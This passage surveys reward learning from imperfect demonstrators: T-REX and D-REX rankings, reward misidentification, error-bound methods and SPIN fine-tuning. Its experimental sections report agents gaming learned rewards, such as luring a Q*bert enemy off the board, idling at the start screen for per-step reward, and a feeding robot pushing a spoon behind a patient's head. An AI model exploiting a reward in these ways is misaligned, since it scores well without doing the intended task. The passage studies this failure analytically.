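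A T-REX agent's score is also an imperfect guide to how well its learned reward extrapolates. Brown and colleagues compared learned and true returns on playthroughs much better than the demonstrations. The two agreed well in Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders, but less well in the other three games. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long matches with no clear winner. In Q*bert, the reward extrapolated poorly, but the agent still achieved a huge score by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick that appears in none of the demonstrations.

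In Hero, where the player has to find a way through a maze, blow up walls and rescue people, T-REX scored 0. It also did badly in some games when Brown and colleagues trained it on play by human novices, which they again ranked by true score. T-REX beat the best novice in Q*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball, but scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge (the best novice had 2,600) and 551 in Ms Pacman (against 1,360). *SPLASH!* (2025) attributes such failures partly to different sections of a long game not being comparable. If one fragment shows the first room of a maze and the other shows the third, the label may reflect where the player was more than how well the player did.

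T-REX's results on the robots depended on the task. In the worst half-cheetah demonstrations, the robot covered a distance of at most 12.5. T-REX's agent covered 46.9, though an agent trained on the true reward reached 199. On the second set of ant demonstrations, T-REX's agent covered 7.3, less than the best demonstration's 54.6.

Brown and colleagues also tried ranking the robot demonstrations by the order in which they were produced, on the assumption that a learner improves with practice. This worked about as well as the true ranking on most of the tests. No one has to judge the demonstrations, but the demonstrator must be noticeably improving.

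### Rankings made by adding noise

Later in 2019, Brown and colleagues proposed disturbance-based reward extrapolation (D-REX), which produces a ranking from unranked demonstrations. It clones the demonstrator's policy, then makes the clone choose a random action with probability ε at each step. Raising ε from 0 to 1 gradually turns the clone into a purely random agent. D-REX records trajectories at several noise levels, ranks those with less noise above those with more, and passes the ranking to T-REX.

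The method assumes that noise makes the clone worse. Their supporting proof counts wrong actions. If the clone picks the optimal action with probability β and there are m actions, it goes wrong with probability

(1 − β)(1 − ε) + ε(m − 1)/m.

This increases with ε only if β is greater than 1/m, meaning the clone is right more often than chance. Our driver never takes N, so β is zero and noise makes wrong choices rarer. The clone earns 1.08 and the random agent earns 1.8, so D-REX would rank them in the wrong order and learn a negative weight.

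*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that if winners and losers are independent draws from two distributions, the Bradley–Terry model recovers the logarithm of the ratio between those distributions. To apply this to the artificial ranking, suppose D-REX compares the clone's trips with purely random ones, and each place has its own reward. The ratio is 0.8 divided by 1/3 at x and 0.2 divided by 1/3 at y, so the learned rewards are 0.88 at x and −0.51 at y, and the reward at z falls without limit. Apart from an added constant, these are the logarithms of the driver's choice probabilities, the same reward that the adversarial discriminator produced.

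In this case D-REX only recovers a visitation-matching reward. To go further, it relies on restrictions on the reward. For example, one driver took N with probability 0.7, L with 0.2 and R with 0.1. If each place has its own reward, D-REX ranks z first but wrongly ranks x above y, because this driver took R least often. If the reward is instead a single weight on the feature, the trend from random trips to the driver's trips makes the weight positive, which puts all three places in the right order.

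In the 2019 tests, the clones' performance fell almost steadily as noise increased on two robots and seven Atari games. D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks. Brown and colleagues also trained agents on the Atari games with a reward of 1 for every time step, which uses no information from the demonstrations.

| Task | Best demonstration | D-REX | Reward of 1 per step | GAIL |
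|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,168 | 2,072 | – | 2,700 |
| Half-cheetah | 188 | 973 | – | 85 |
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,584 | 1,778 |
| Breakout | 59 | 95 | 69 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 134 | 248 | 0 | 62 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 | −3.4 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 22,544 | 17,074 | 738 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 1 | 554 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,123 | 624 | 365 |

In Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert, an agent rewarded only for staying alive also beat the best demonstration, so D-REX's success in those games isn't strong evidence that it inferred what the demonstrator wanted. Its results in Enduro and Seaquest are better evidence, because an agent can stay alive indefinitely in those games by doing nothing. GAIL did much better in the D-REX experiments than in the T-REX experiments. It came close to the demonstrator's average score in Q*bert and slightly exceeded it in Beam Rider and Seaquest,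 which is about what a method that matches visitation counts should achieve.

In the Atari games, some D-REX agents stayed at the start screen and collected a small reward at every step. Brown and colleagues fixed this by adding four recordings of an agent doing nothing to the bottom of each ranking, and acknowledged that this builds in some knowledge of the games.

*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) objects that noise may not lower performance steadily in more complex domains. It also notes that D-REX assumes all demonstrations are of the same standard and adds variety artificially, although real collections often mix skilled and unskilled demonstrators.

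### How accurate the reward has to be

The earlier condition for beating the demonstrator, that the demonstrator's suboptimality exceeds d + 2e/(1 − γ), comes from the D-REX paper. Here e is the largest reward error in any state, and d measures how far the learner's behaviour is from optimal. At a discount of 0.99, 1/(1 − γ) is 100, so a reward error of 0.01 per state makes the second term 2. The guarantee then requires the demonstrator's return to be more than 2 below optimal. This is a modest requirement if rewards lie between 0 and 1, because the highest possible return is 100. With an error of 0.1 per state, the guarantee requires a shortfall of more than 20.

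If the learner fully optimises the learned reward, we can drop d. Any policy's return under the learned reward differs from its true return by at most e/(1 − γ). In the worst case, it is too high by that much for the learner's policy and too low by that much for the optimal policy, so the learner's true return is at most 2e/(1 − γ) below the optimal return.

The bound is still very conservative. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Preferences*, a walk-through of both methods, points out that one large error can break the condition, even in a state that no sensible policy would visit. At the junction, the formula bounds the loss at 20e, but the agent collects only one reward per trip, so the loss can't actually exceed 1.8e.

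### How much ambiguity comparisons remove

Brown and colleagues' other theorems concern how quickly comparisons narrow down the reward. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, and let Φ(τ) be the discounted feature totals of a trajectory. A judgement that τⱼ beats τᵢ means that

w · [Φ(τⱼ) − Φ(τᵢ)] > 0.

This condition cuts the space of possible weights with a plane through the origin and keeps one half. If each new comparison halves what is left, k comparisons leave 1/2ᵏ of the original space. Ruling out 99% of the weights then takes log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 comparisons, so seven are enough.

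Real rankings are less efficient. The junction illustrates this when we return to two features, speed and scenery, with values 1 and 1 at x, 1 and 3 at y, and 4 and 2 at z. The table assumes that all directions of the weights are equally likely at the start.

| What we know | Share of weights left | Share of those that put z first |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 40% |
| y beats x | 50% | 40% |
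| z is the best place | 40% | 100% |
| The full order of z, y and x | 20% | 100% |

The driver's ranking of y above x rules out half of the weights, because it shows that scenery counts in favour of a place. But x and y have the same speed, so we learn nothing about the value of speed, and z is no more likely to be the best place than before. A hundred more comparisons of this driver's trips would repeat the same constraint. Brown and colleagues accept that sampling random constraints is infeasible in practice. One person's demonstrations tend to resemble each other, and comparisons between them tend to impose similar constraints.

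The last two rows illustrate another of their theorems, that a full ranking of all policies never leaves more ambiguity than knowing the optimal policy does. But a full ranking includes the optimal policy, which an imperfect demonstrator may never show.

Even random comparisons don't always halve the set of remaining wrong rewards. The proof assumes that about half of all comparisons contradict each wrong reward, but few contradict a reward that is nearly right. With two features, the probability that a random comparison rules out a wrong direction is its angle from the true one divided by 180 degrees. On average, 1/(k + 1) of the wrong directions remain after k comparisons, so seven comparisons leave an eighth, and removing 99% takes 99. The assumption is more accurate when there are many features, because most wrong directions are then nearly at right angles to the true one. With a hundred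 features, seven random comparisons leave less than 1%.

Comparing whole trips from the same starting point also can't reveal potential shaping, so a reward that ranks every trip correctly can still fail when the roads are swapped. T-REX avoids this problem by making the reward depend only on the observed state, which is another assumption that doesn't come from the ranking. Kim and colleagues proved in 2026 that ranking-based estimators can stay wrong by a fixed amount even when a mixture of the demonstrators is nearly optimal.

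### Combining rankings with matching

Visitation matching can be described as learning from rankings. *A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning* (Sikchi, Saran and colleagues, 2022) sets up a game in which one player adjusts the reward to satisfy a list of rankings and the other adjusts the policy to maximise that reward. GAIL and adversarial IRL correspond to a game whose only ranking places the demonstrator above the current learner, and whose reward makes the gap between them as wide as possible. T-REX corresponds to a fixed list of ranked demonstrations. Matching goes wrong with an imperfect demonstrator because its one ranking becomes false once the learner outperforms the demonstrator. A learner at the junction that discovers N earns 2.7, but the learned reward still has to rank it below the driver.

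Sikchi and colleagues' method combines both kinds of ranking. For each pair, it pushes the reward towards 0 in the states of the worse behaviour and towards a chosen number k in the states of the better one, by minimising the squared differences. If the only pair is the learner and the demonstrator, the best reward is

r(u) = k ρ_E(u) / [ρ(u) + ρ_E(u)],

where ρ and ρ_E are now the learner's and the demonstrator's counts of each state. Once the two match, this is k/2 wherever the demonstrator goes, as uninformative as GAIL's discriminator. Sikchi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not learn reusable rewards.

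The extra rankings helped the learner imitate. In the 2022 experiments, the learner saw only the demonstrator's states, and its tasks included opening a door and turning a pen in a simulated hand. Adding ten other trajectories, ranked by the true reward, made these tasks solvable, while imitation methods without them failed. T-REX, which used the rankings without matching, did not come close to the demonstrator's performance either.

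But this helped the learner match a good demonstrator rather than outperform a bad one. Sikchi and colleagues' main theorem bounds the absolute difference between the learner's true return and the demonstrator's, so a tighter bound leaves the learner less room to outperform the demonstrator.

Combining the two sources can also create new errors. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) analyses a loss that raises the rewards of demonstrations and lowers those of the learner's own trajectories. The loss raises a demonstration's reward more if that reward is already high, so an accidental early difference in reward between two demonstrations grows. Suppose the model assigns a high reward to demonstration C and a low one to demonstration B, while the learner's behaviour A is actually worse than both. The loss is already low if A's reward is between theirs.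 If the learner then tries something like B, it receives less reward and goes back to A.

### Ranking-based rewards outside their data

A reward can predict rankings almost perfectly and still be a bad thing to optimise. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained rewards on 52,326 comparisons in each of three simulated robot tasks. They made the trajectories by adding noise to a good policy and ranked them by the true reward. On comparisons the rewards had not seen, they were right between 93% and 98% of the time. Agents that optimised them succeeded much less often than agents with the true reward:

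| Task | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards gave these poor policies higher returns than the truly optimal policies, so the rewards were at fault, not the reinforcement learning. In the feeding task, nearly all trajectories approached the patient's mouth from the front, so the learned reward always increased as the signed distance to the mouth decreased. As a result, the robot moved the spoon towards and even behind the patient's head. The reward still ranked the training data correctly, because signed and absolute distance differ only where almost no trajectories had gone.

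Pukdee and colleagues give the general reason. When the Bradley–Terry model can represent the preferences, training recovers them for the pairs that occur in the data. When it can't, training finds the closest approximation, weighted by how often each pair occurs. In both cases, the result for other pairs depends on what their items have in common with the items in the data. A reward could predict our driver's comparisons perfectly and still be completely wrong about z.

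In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) measured what happens as an agent optimises such a reward harder. Their planner starts from a policy cloned from demonstrations. At each step it simulates 256 random variations on that policy's plan, scores them with the learned reward, and carries out a weighted average of them, with more weight on those that score higher. The difference in weight is slight in gentle search and grows as the search gets harder, until the average depends almost entirely on the highest-scoring variation.

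| Task and source of the reward | True return, gentle search | True return, hard search |
|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, true reward | 884 | 980 |
| Half-cheetah, labels from online workers | 480 | 262 |
| Opening a drawer, 500 synthetic labels | 707 | 504 |
| Opening a drawer, 2,000 synthetic labels | 899 | 948 |
| Sliding a plate, 2,000 synthetic labels | 977 | 319 |

The cloned half-cheetah policy scored 412, so gentle search with the workers' labels did better than the cloned policy and hard search did worse. Careful labelling didn't prevent this. One of the researchers labelled 300 pairs of drawer trajectories and, excluding ties, agreed with the true ranking on 97.6%. The drawer opened in all 20 runs with the gentlest search and in none with harder search.

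Their analysis explains why accuracy on held-out comparisons is a poor warning. Let σ be the spread of the learned reward's errors across the plans under consideration. If the planner shifts its weight among N plans, giving plan i a weight of wᵢ/N, the true gain can differ from the predicted gain by at most σ times s, where

s² = (1/N) Σᵢ (wᵢ − 1)².

Choosing the best of 256 plans makes s about 16. If the predicted scores follow a bell curve, the best plan's score is only about three standard deviations above the average, so choosing it is guaranteed to help only if σ is less than about a fifth of the scores' standard deviation. Held-out comparisons measure errors on the old trajectories, but σ depends on the planner's new ones. For rewards built from features, the number of labels needed grows in proportion to how much more widely the new plans vary than the labelled pairs did.

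This suggests collecting new comparisons from the regions the agent is moving into. Of the remedies Bakshi and Bose tried, labelling the planner's own trajectories helped most. The safest was using 100 ranked pairs of the planner's proposals to decide how hard to search. It kept between 86% and 94% of the cloned policy's return on the drawer and plate tasks, so it mainly protected the learner's existing performance rather than improving it.

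*PAWS* (2026) addresses a related mismatch between the comparisons, which concern whole segments of behaviour, and reinforcement learning, which uses the reward one step at a time. *PAWS* updates the policy on whole segments, so it uses the learned values in the same form in which the comparisons tested them. Similar transfer problems appear with language models. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that rewards trained on weak preference labels can look successful on familiar data but fail on other preference datasets.

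The most favourable recent evidence comes from much broader data. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a reward for robots on over a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot and from people. They tested it on 976 new trajectories from other scenes, including some from robots absent from the training data. For each task, they scored how well the final rewards ordered failed, partly successful and successful attempts, from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for a perfect one. A reward trained only to predict progress in successful demonstrations scored 0.31. Adding comparisons between trajectories raised this to 0.54, and including failed attempts in the comparisons raised it to 0.64.

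The same additions hardly changed how well the reward tracked progress within successful attempts, where the correlation stayed between 0.93 and 0.95. So the comparisons mainly helped the reward detect failure, which successful demonstrations don't show. On a real robot arm, reinforcement learning with the reward from the full version raised a policy's success rate on one task from 20% to 85%.

Liang and colleagues produced the comparisons without asking anyone for new judgements. They paired successes with failures, videos of the right task with videos of the wrong one, and normal videos with partly rewound ones. The reward also started from a model already trained on images and text. When they replaced that model with a network without this training, the ordering score on the new trajectories fell to 0.01, so the comparisons alone did not produce a reward that worked in new scenes.

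## Several imperfect demonstrators with known limits on their errors

A ranking shows that one trip was better than another, but not how good either was. An analyst may instead know roughly how large a demonstrator's errors are. For example, a racing team may be unable to write down what makes a good lap, but confident that its test driver's laps are never far from the best possible. Setting such a limit doesn't require comparing demonstrators or modeling why they make mistakes.

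### Adding imperfect drivers to a perfect one

*Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) adds imperfect demonstrators to a perfect one. A reward fits if it makes the perfect demonstrator optimal and each imperfect demonstrator i earns at most ξᵢ less than the perfect one from every starting state.

As before, every reward that fits the perfect demonstrator is a shaping term minus a non-negative penalty c(u, a) on the actions it doesn't take. An imperfect demonstrator's suboptimality is the total of the penalties it incurs, so its bound limits them:

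Σ ρᵢ(u, a) c(u, a) ≤ ξᵢ.

For the perfect driver who always takes N, the true penalties are 1.8 for L and 0.9 for R. If we know that a second driver always takes R and loses at most 1 per trip, then the penalty for R is at most 1. Adding our original driver, with a bound of 1.62, limits the penalty for L to at most 2.03.

An imperfect demonstrator helps narrow down the reward only if it acts differently from the perfect one and the limit on its error is fairly small. In an example by Poiani and colleagues, an agent chooses between two actions with rewards between 0 and 1. A perfect demonstrator's choice rules out half of the possible pairs of rewards. A second demonstrator, who takes the other action and is known to lose at most 0.5 in reward by doing so, rules out a quarter of the remaining pairs.

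Poiani and colleagues also derived bounds that don't require knowing the reward. If a demonstrator optimises the right reward with the wrong discount γ′, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, its suboptimality is at most

2|γ − γ′| / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ′)].

For γ = 0.9 and γ′ = 0.89, the bound is 1.8. For γ′ = 0.8, it is 10, the highest possible return, so it excludes nothing. Similar formulas apply to a demonstrator who plans with slightly wrong dynamics, or whose action probabilities are close to the perfect demonstrator's.

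They tested the idea on a simulated forest-management problem with ten states, using the unfinished policies of a planning algorithm as imperfect demonstrators. The bounds substantially lowered the largest possible penalty for many actions, but the researchers had calculated those bounds from the true reward.

### Turning each bound into a constraint

An analyst with a perfect demonstrator could copy it in the original environment. Kim and colleagues asked in 2026 what an analyst can achieve with imperfect demonstrators and bounds on their errors. The analyst declares a bound εₖ for each demonstrator k, and a reward fits if no demonstrator's suboptimality under it exceeds its bound. Like PAGAR's margin, these bounds keep the true reward in the set of fitting rewards, as long as each bound is at least as large as the demonstrator's actual suboptimality. Requiring strict optimality would exclude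 the true reward.

Checking a reward against every possible policy would take too long, so the method introduces a number v(u) for each state and requires

v(u) ≥ r(u, a) + γ Σ P(u′ | u, a) v(u′) for every u and a,

Σ p₀(u) v(u) − Σ r(u, a) ρₖ(u, a) ≤ εₖ for every demonstrator k.

The first condition makes v(u) at least as large as the best return obtainable from u. The second can then hold only if demonstrator k's return is within εₖ of the best. Both conditions are linear in r and v, so linear programming can search for a reward that satisfies them for all demonstrators.

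Kim and colleagues use only non-negative rewards that sum to one, because otherwise dividing every reward by a large enough number would satisfy any bound on suboptimality. They also scale visitation counts to sum to one, so no suboptimality can exceed 1.

Each new demonstrator adds a constraint, so the set of rewards that fit can shrink but never grow. It shrinks exactly when some reward that fits the earlier demonstrators would make the new demonstrator's suboptimality larger than its bound. Kim and colleagues also give a condition that is easier to check. The set shrinks if the new bound is below α divided by the number of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited, where α is the share of the new demonstrator's visits that fall on pairs none of them visited.

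The proof uses a reward that is the same for every pair the earlier demonstrators visited and zero elsewhere. Under this reward, the earlier demonstrators are all optimal, but the new one loses the reward for one pair times the share of its visits spent elsewhere. The rewards have to sum to one, so if the earlier demonstrators visited 100 pairs, each of those pairs has a reward of 0.01. If the new demonstrator spends a fifth of its visits elsewhere, it loses 0.002, and the bound on its error has to be below that to rule out this reward.

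### Three poor drivers and one reward

Demonstrators who each perform poorly can together rule out every wrong reward. Suppose a trip passes three junctions with two roads each, and ignore discounting. At every junction one road is worth 1 and the other 0, but we don't know which, so there are eight possible rewards. Each of three drivers knows the better road at a different junction and tosses a coin at the other two. Each driver gets an average reward of 2, when the maximum is 3, and follows the best route on only a quarter of trips. We observe their choices and know that none of them averages more than 1 below the maximum.

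If a reward is wrong about the first junction, the first driver always takes the road that this reward makes worthless, and so loses 1 there. The driver also loses ½ on average at each of the other two junctions, where a coin toss decides the road, whichever road is better. The total loss of 2 exceeds the bound, so the first driver's bound rules out the four rewards that are wrong about the first junction. The second driver's bound rules out two more, and the third driver's rules out the last wrong one. With ten junctions, ten such drivers and bounds of 4.5, each driver would follow the best route once in 512 trips on average, but together their bounds would rule out all 1,023 wrong rewards.

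This depends on the bounds. With three junctions, a bound of 2 rules out none of the eight rewards, and a bound below 1 rules out all of them, including the true one.

The result also depends on the drivers not sharing a bad habit. Suppose each driver always takes the worse road at the junctions they don't know, so each loses 2. If each driver's loss is bounded by 2, five of the eight rewards still fit. One of the five is wrong about every junction, and under that reward each driver loses only 1.

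### Two recovery theorems

Kim and colleagues proved two general results about how close the fitting rewards are to those that fit a perfect demonstrator with counts ρ*. They measure the error as the perfect demonstrator's largest suboptimality under any fitting reward.

The closeness theorem applies to any weighted average of the demonstrators. If ρ is the average of their counts and ε the average of their bounds, with the same weights, then

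error ≤ Σ |ρ(u, a) − ρ*(u, a)| + ε.

The average is suboptimal by at most ε, because suboptimality is linear in the counts. No reward exceeds 1, so replacing ρ with ρ* changes the return by at most the total difference between them. The theorem is useful only if some demonstrators are nearly perfect, since otherwise all the valid bounds are large. For the three drivers with coins, the right side is 3 however we weight them, and no one can lose more than 3 on a trip.

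The coverage theorem doesn't need a nearly perfect demonstrator. Take any reward r̃ under which the perfect demonstrator would lose more than δ. Suppose there is a demonstrator k, and a reward r′ that does fit the perfect demonstrator, such that

- k's suboptimality under r′ is between εₖ − δ and εₖ, and
- the perfect demonstrator's lead over k is at least as large under r̃ as under r′.

Under r̃, demonstrator k's suboptimality is the perfect demonstrator's suboptimality plus the amount by which the perfect demonstrator outperforms k. The first term is more than δ and the second is at least εₖ − δ, so the sum exceeds εₖ, the limit on k's error, and r̃ is ruled out. If this holds for every r̃ under which the perfect demonstrator's suboptimality is more than δ, the error is at most δ.

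In the example, let r′ be the true reward and let r̃ be wrong only about the first junction. The perfect driver scores 1 more than the first driver under both rewards, and falls 1 short of the best possible score under r̃. The first driver therefore falls 2 short under r̃, as we found before.

Kim and colleagues show that a finite number of demonstrators can be enough for this theorem. Their result requires tight bounds as well as sufficient coverage, although they describe it as requiring only coverage. The bounds must be tight because each demonstrator the result relies on must come within δ of its bound under some reward that fits.

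### Data that mislead the other estimators

Kim and colleagues also constructed data on which the error of maximum-entropy and ranking-based estimators stays constant, while the closeness theorem guarantees that the error of their own method is arbitrarily small.

The example for maximum-entropy IRL has two actions, L and R, whose rewards sum to one, and R is better. A careful driver takes R nine times in ten and has a bound of 0.1 on lost reward. Three careless drivers always take L and have bounds of 1, which exclude nothing. If a reward favours L by some amount, the careful driver loses nine tenths of that amount, so the bound allows L a lead of at most 0.11. L makes up 77.5% of the drivers' pooled choices, and maximum-entropy IRL at temperature 1 gives it the whole reward, which is the largest error possible. Assigning the careless drivers a temperature of 10 reduces their influence,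 but 14 careless drivers would produce the same result. For any fixed temperatures, enough careless drivers can outweigh the careful one.

A reward learned from correct rankings can still violate the known limits on the demonstrators' errors. Suppose drivers choose among three roads, L, N and R, and N is the best. One driver always takes N, two take R 97 times in 100 and N otherwise, and one always takes L. An analyst correctly ranks each of the first three drivers above the last. If the rewards are non-negative and sum to one, the likelihood that T-REX and D-REX use is highest when all the reward is on R, because two of the three comparisons rank a driver who mostly takes R above the one who takes L. The limit on the error of the driver who always takes N is zero, which rules this reward out.

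In the ranking example, the estimator would put N first if the analyst also ranked the driver who takes N above one of those who mostly take R. Both examples also include a perfect or nearly perfect demonstrator with a tight bound, so they show how useful it is to know which demonstrator to trust, but they don't cover the case where every demonstrator is poor.

### Portals and arithmetic tools

Kim and colleagues tested that case on a 20-by-20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 portals that carry an agent from one cell to another. In one version, each demonstrator knew a different portal and ignored the rest. In the other, the first demonstrator knew one portal, the second knew two, and so on up to the last, who knew all 20. The table gives the suboptimality of the truly best policy under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

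| Demonstrators' knowledge | Number of demonstrators | Kim and colleagues' method | Maximum-entropy IRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One portal each | 1 | 0.389 | 0.564 |
| One portal each | 20 | 0.043 | 0.550 |
| Increasing from 1 to 20 portals | 1 | 0.428 | 0.594 |
| Increasing from 1 to 20 portals | 20 | 0.002 | 0.330 |

Adding demonstrators barely helped maximum-entropy IRL when each demonstrator knew only one portal. The method fits its reward to the combined data, in which 19 of the 20 demonstrators walked past any given portal.

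However, a constant reward would get a perfect score of 0 on this measure. Kim and colleagues' method excludes constant rewards by choosing, among the rewards that fit, one that maximises the demonstrators' average lead over a worse baseline policy. The scores still don't measure how much true reward an agent would earn by optimising the learned one. The experiment also used the same bound of 0.1 for every demonstrator, whether they knew one portal or all 20, so it didn't test the method with different bounds for different demonstrators.

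The second experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model. Each task was an arithmetic question that required a chain of one to five calls to tools for adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and taking powers. Each of five demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. The researchers replaced the hard constraints with penalties in the training loss and measured how often the trained model scored a correct answer above one with a single wrong tool name.

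The method's average win rate was 0.702, rising from 0.637 with one demonstrator to 0.752 with five. Maximum-entropy IRL averaged 0.323, below the 0.5 that a constant reward scores with ties broken at random. The combined demonstrations contained many wrong calls, and maximum-entropy IRL learned to reward them.

Here, Kim and colleagues' method also learned from a baseline answer with "unknown" in place of every tool. Training pushed the demonstrations' scores above the score of this answer. Maximum-entropy IRL had no such example of bad behaviour, so we can't tell how much of the difference between the methods came from the bounds.

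### Choosing the bounds

Analysts often don't know how suboptimal their demonstrators are. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose bounds and gradually tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data. But measuring performance requires an independent way of recognising good behaviour, which the analyst lacks if the reward is unknown.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) instead estimates each demonstrator's skill from the data. This removes the need to declare error bounds but again requires a model of how demonstrators make mistakes.

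If a bound on a demonstrator's error is too low, it excludes the true reward. In the three-junction example, the set of rewards satisfying the bounds became empty because we had fixed the size of the rewards. In general, a constant reward satisfies every bound, so the analyst can always find a reward that fits and cannot tell from this that the true reward has been excluded.

*Reward Compatibility* replaces the hard cut-off with a measure of how far a demonstrator's suboptimality under a given reward falls outside the declared range. If we declared a bound of 1.5 for our original driver, who actually loses 1.62, the true reward would miss the bound by only 0.12 and could stay under consideration. This approach also scales better, because checking particular rewards doesn't require observing the demonstrator in every state. The paper proves that learning the whole set of fitting rewards can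 require this, even when the rewards and dynamics are linear in known features.

### Choosing among the rewards that fit

Constant rewards satisfy the bounds, and so do other unhelpful ones. If the rewards at x, y and z were 3, 2 and 1, the reverse of the true order, our original driver would lose 0.18, so an upper bound of 1.62 can't exclude that reward.

Kim and colleagues' selection rule doesn't help here. It assumes that the baseline is worse than the demonstrator, and they suggest using a random policy when there is no natural baseline. At the junction, a random policy earns 1.8 and our driver earns 1.08, so the assumption is false. If rewards must lie between 0 and 3, the rule selects a reward of 3 at x and 0 at y and z, and an agent that optimises this reward always takes L.

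They offer two further ways to narrow the choice. The first requires any action that no demonstrator took to be worse than the best available action by a fixed margin, which would count against N here. The second adds known performance gaps between pairs of demonstrators. This rules out constant rewards, but the analyst must know which demonstrator in each pair is better and by at least how much.

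A lower bound on a demonstrator's suboptimality can also exclude constant rewards. Both *Reward Compatibility* and Poiani and colleagues allow for lower bounds, which can be more informative than upper bounds when the demonstrator is poor. If rewards lie between 0 and 3 and x were the best place, our original driver could lose at most 0.54, by taking R one time in five. A lower bound of 0.6 on the driver's loss therefore rules out every reward that makes x the best place. But even knowing that the loss is exactly 1.62, we couldn't tell whether the best place is y or z.

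## Language models trained on demonstrations

Much of a language model's training is imitation. In supervised fine-tuning, demonstrators (people or other language models) write responses to a set of prompts, and the model learns to predict those responses. The responses may be careless or wrong, and developers often want a model that does better than its demonstrators.

### Text as a decision process

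A language model writes a response one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) treats the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) describes the dynamics as "deterministic, known, and tree-structured". Adding a given token always produces the same longer text, and only one sequence of tokens leads from a prompt to any given text.

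Without discounting, the visitation count of a text and a next token is the probability that a response begins with that text followed by that token. The count of a response's last token is therefore the probability of the whole response, and each earlier count is the sum of the probabilities of all responses that share that beginning. Two models have the same visitation counts exactly when each response has the same probability under both.

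Known, fixed dynamics remove some of the difficulties of earlier sections. Nothing like a landslide can change which text follows from a token, so potential shaping stays harmless. The 2008 maximum-entropy formula, which goes wrong when the dynamics are random, is exact here. If soft-optimal writers at temperature 1 give one response four times as often as another, its total reward is higher by log 4, or about 1.39. Only a constant for each prompt remains undetermined. (A model that holds a conversation or runs programs is in a different position, because the user's replies and the programs' output are part of the dynamics and can change.)

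The other two difficulties remain. Writers can be imperfect, like the demonstrators in Kim and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, who each knew only one tool. Writers have also produced only a tiny fraction of the possible responses, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ responses of 20 tokens.

### Why fine-tuning aims at the writers' level

Supervised fine-tuning minimises the average of −log p(y | x) over the written responses y to prompts x, where p is the model's probability. This average equals a constant plus

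Σ p_data(y | x) log [p_data(y | x) / p(y | x)],

averaged over prompts, where p_data is the distribution of the writers' responses. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the model to the data. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are equal. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, fine-tuning is therefore visitation matching. The model's responses are then as good as the writers' on average, by any measure of quality.

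Suppose a question has three possible answers, A, B and C, worth 1, 2 and 3. Like our original driver, the writers give A four times in five, B once in five and never C. Their answers average 1.2, and so do those of a perfectly fine-tuned model.

A model can still outperform its writers if it samples less randomly than they wrote. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a model to imitate chess games and found that it sometimes played better than every player in its data. They proved that low-temperature sampling, which favours the tokens to which the model assigns the highest probability, can make this possible. If ten players each blunder in a different tenth of positions and otherwise agree on a good move, the most common move is good in every position. The same noise removal helped the driver who mostly took the better road. In our example, as with the original driver,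 it makes the results worse, because the model always answers A. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this noise removal "skill denoising". They add two other ways of surpassing the writers, skill selection and skill generalisation, and find that several kinds of diversity in the data help.

### Self-play that stops at the data

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, proposed a method called SPIN for getting more out of the same demonstrations. In each round, the current model p_t writes a response y′ to every prompt. Training then looks for a new model p that minimises the average of

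ℓ( λ log [p(y | x) / p_t(y | x)] − λ log [p(y′ | x) / p_t(y′ | x)] ),

where y is the written response, λ is a positive constant and ℓ(z) = log(1 + exp(−z)). This is the pairwise loss that T-REX uses, with the written response always ranked above the model's own.

Their main theorem is that training stops once the model matches the data. If p_t equals p_data, then y and y′ come from the same distribution, so the quantity inside ℓ averages zero whatever the new model is. Because ℓ is convex, the average loss can't be lower than ℓ(0), and leaving the model unchanged achieves that value. If the model doesn't match the data, then for some λ an update lowers the loss.

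They also show that, if the model is flexible enough, each round gives

p_{t+1}(y | x) ∝ p_t(y | x) · [p_data(y | x) / p_t(y | x)]^(1/λ).

With λ = 2 and a model that starts by giving A and B equally often, A's share rises to 0.67, 0.74 and 0.77 in the first three rounds and approaches 0.8. The average quality of the model's answers falls from 1.5 towards 1.2 because it is learning the writers' preference for the worse answer. The reward implied by each round is λ log(p_{t+1} / p_t). This approaches zero for every response as the model converges, so SPIN, like GAIL, leaves no reward to reuse.

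In 2024 experiments, SPIN raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on six benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16. The first round added 2.66 points and the second added 1.32. Later gains shrank towards zero. After two rounds, the model did better than a version trained on about 62,000 preference pairs.

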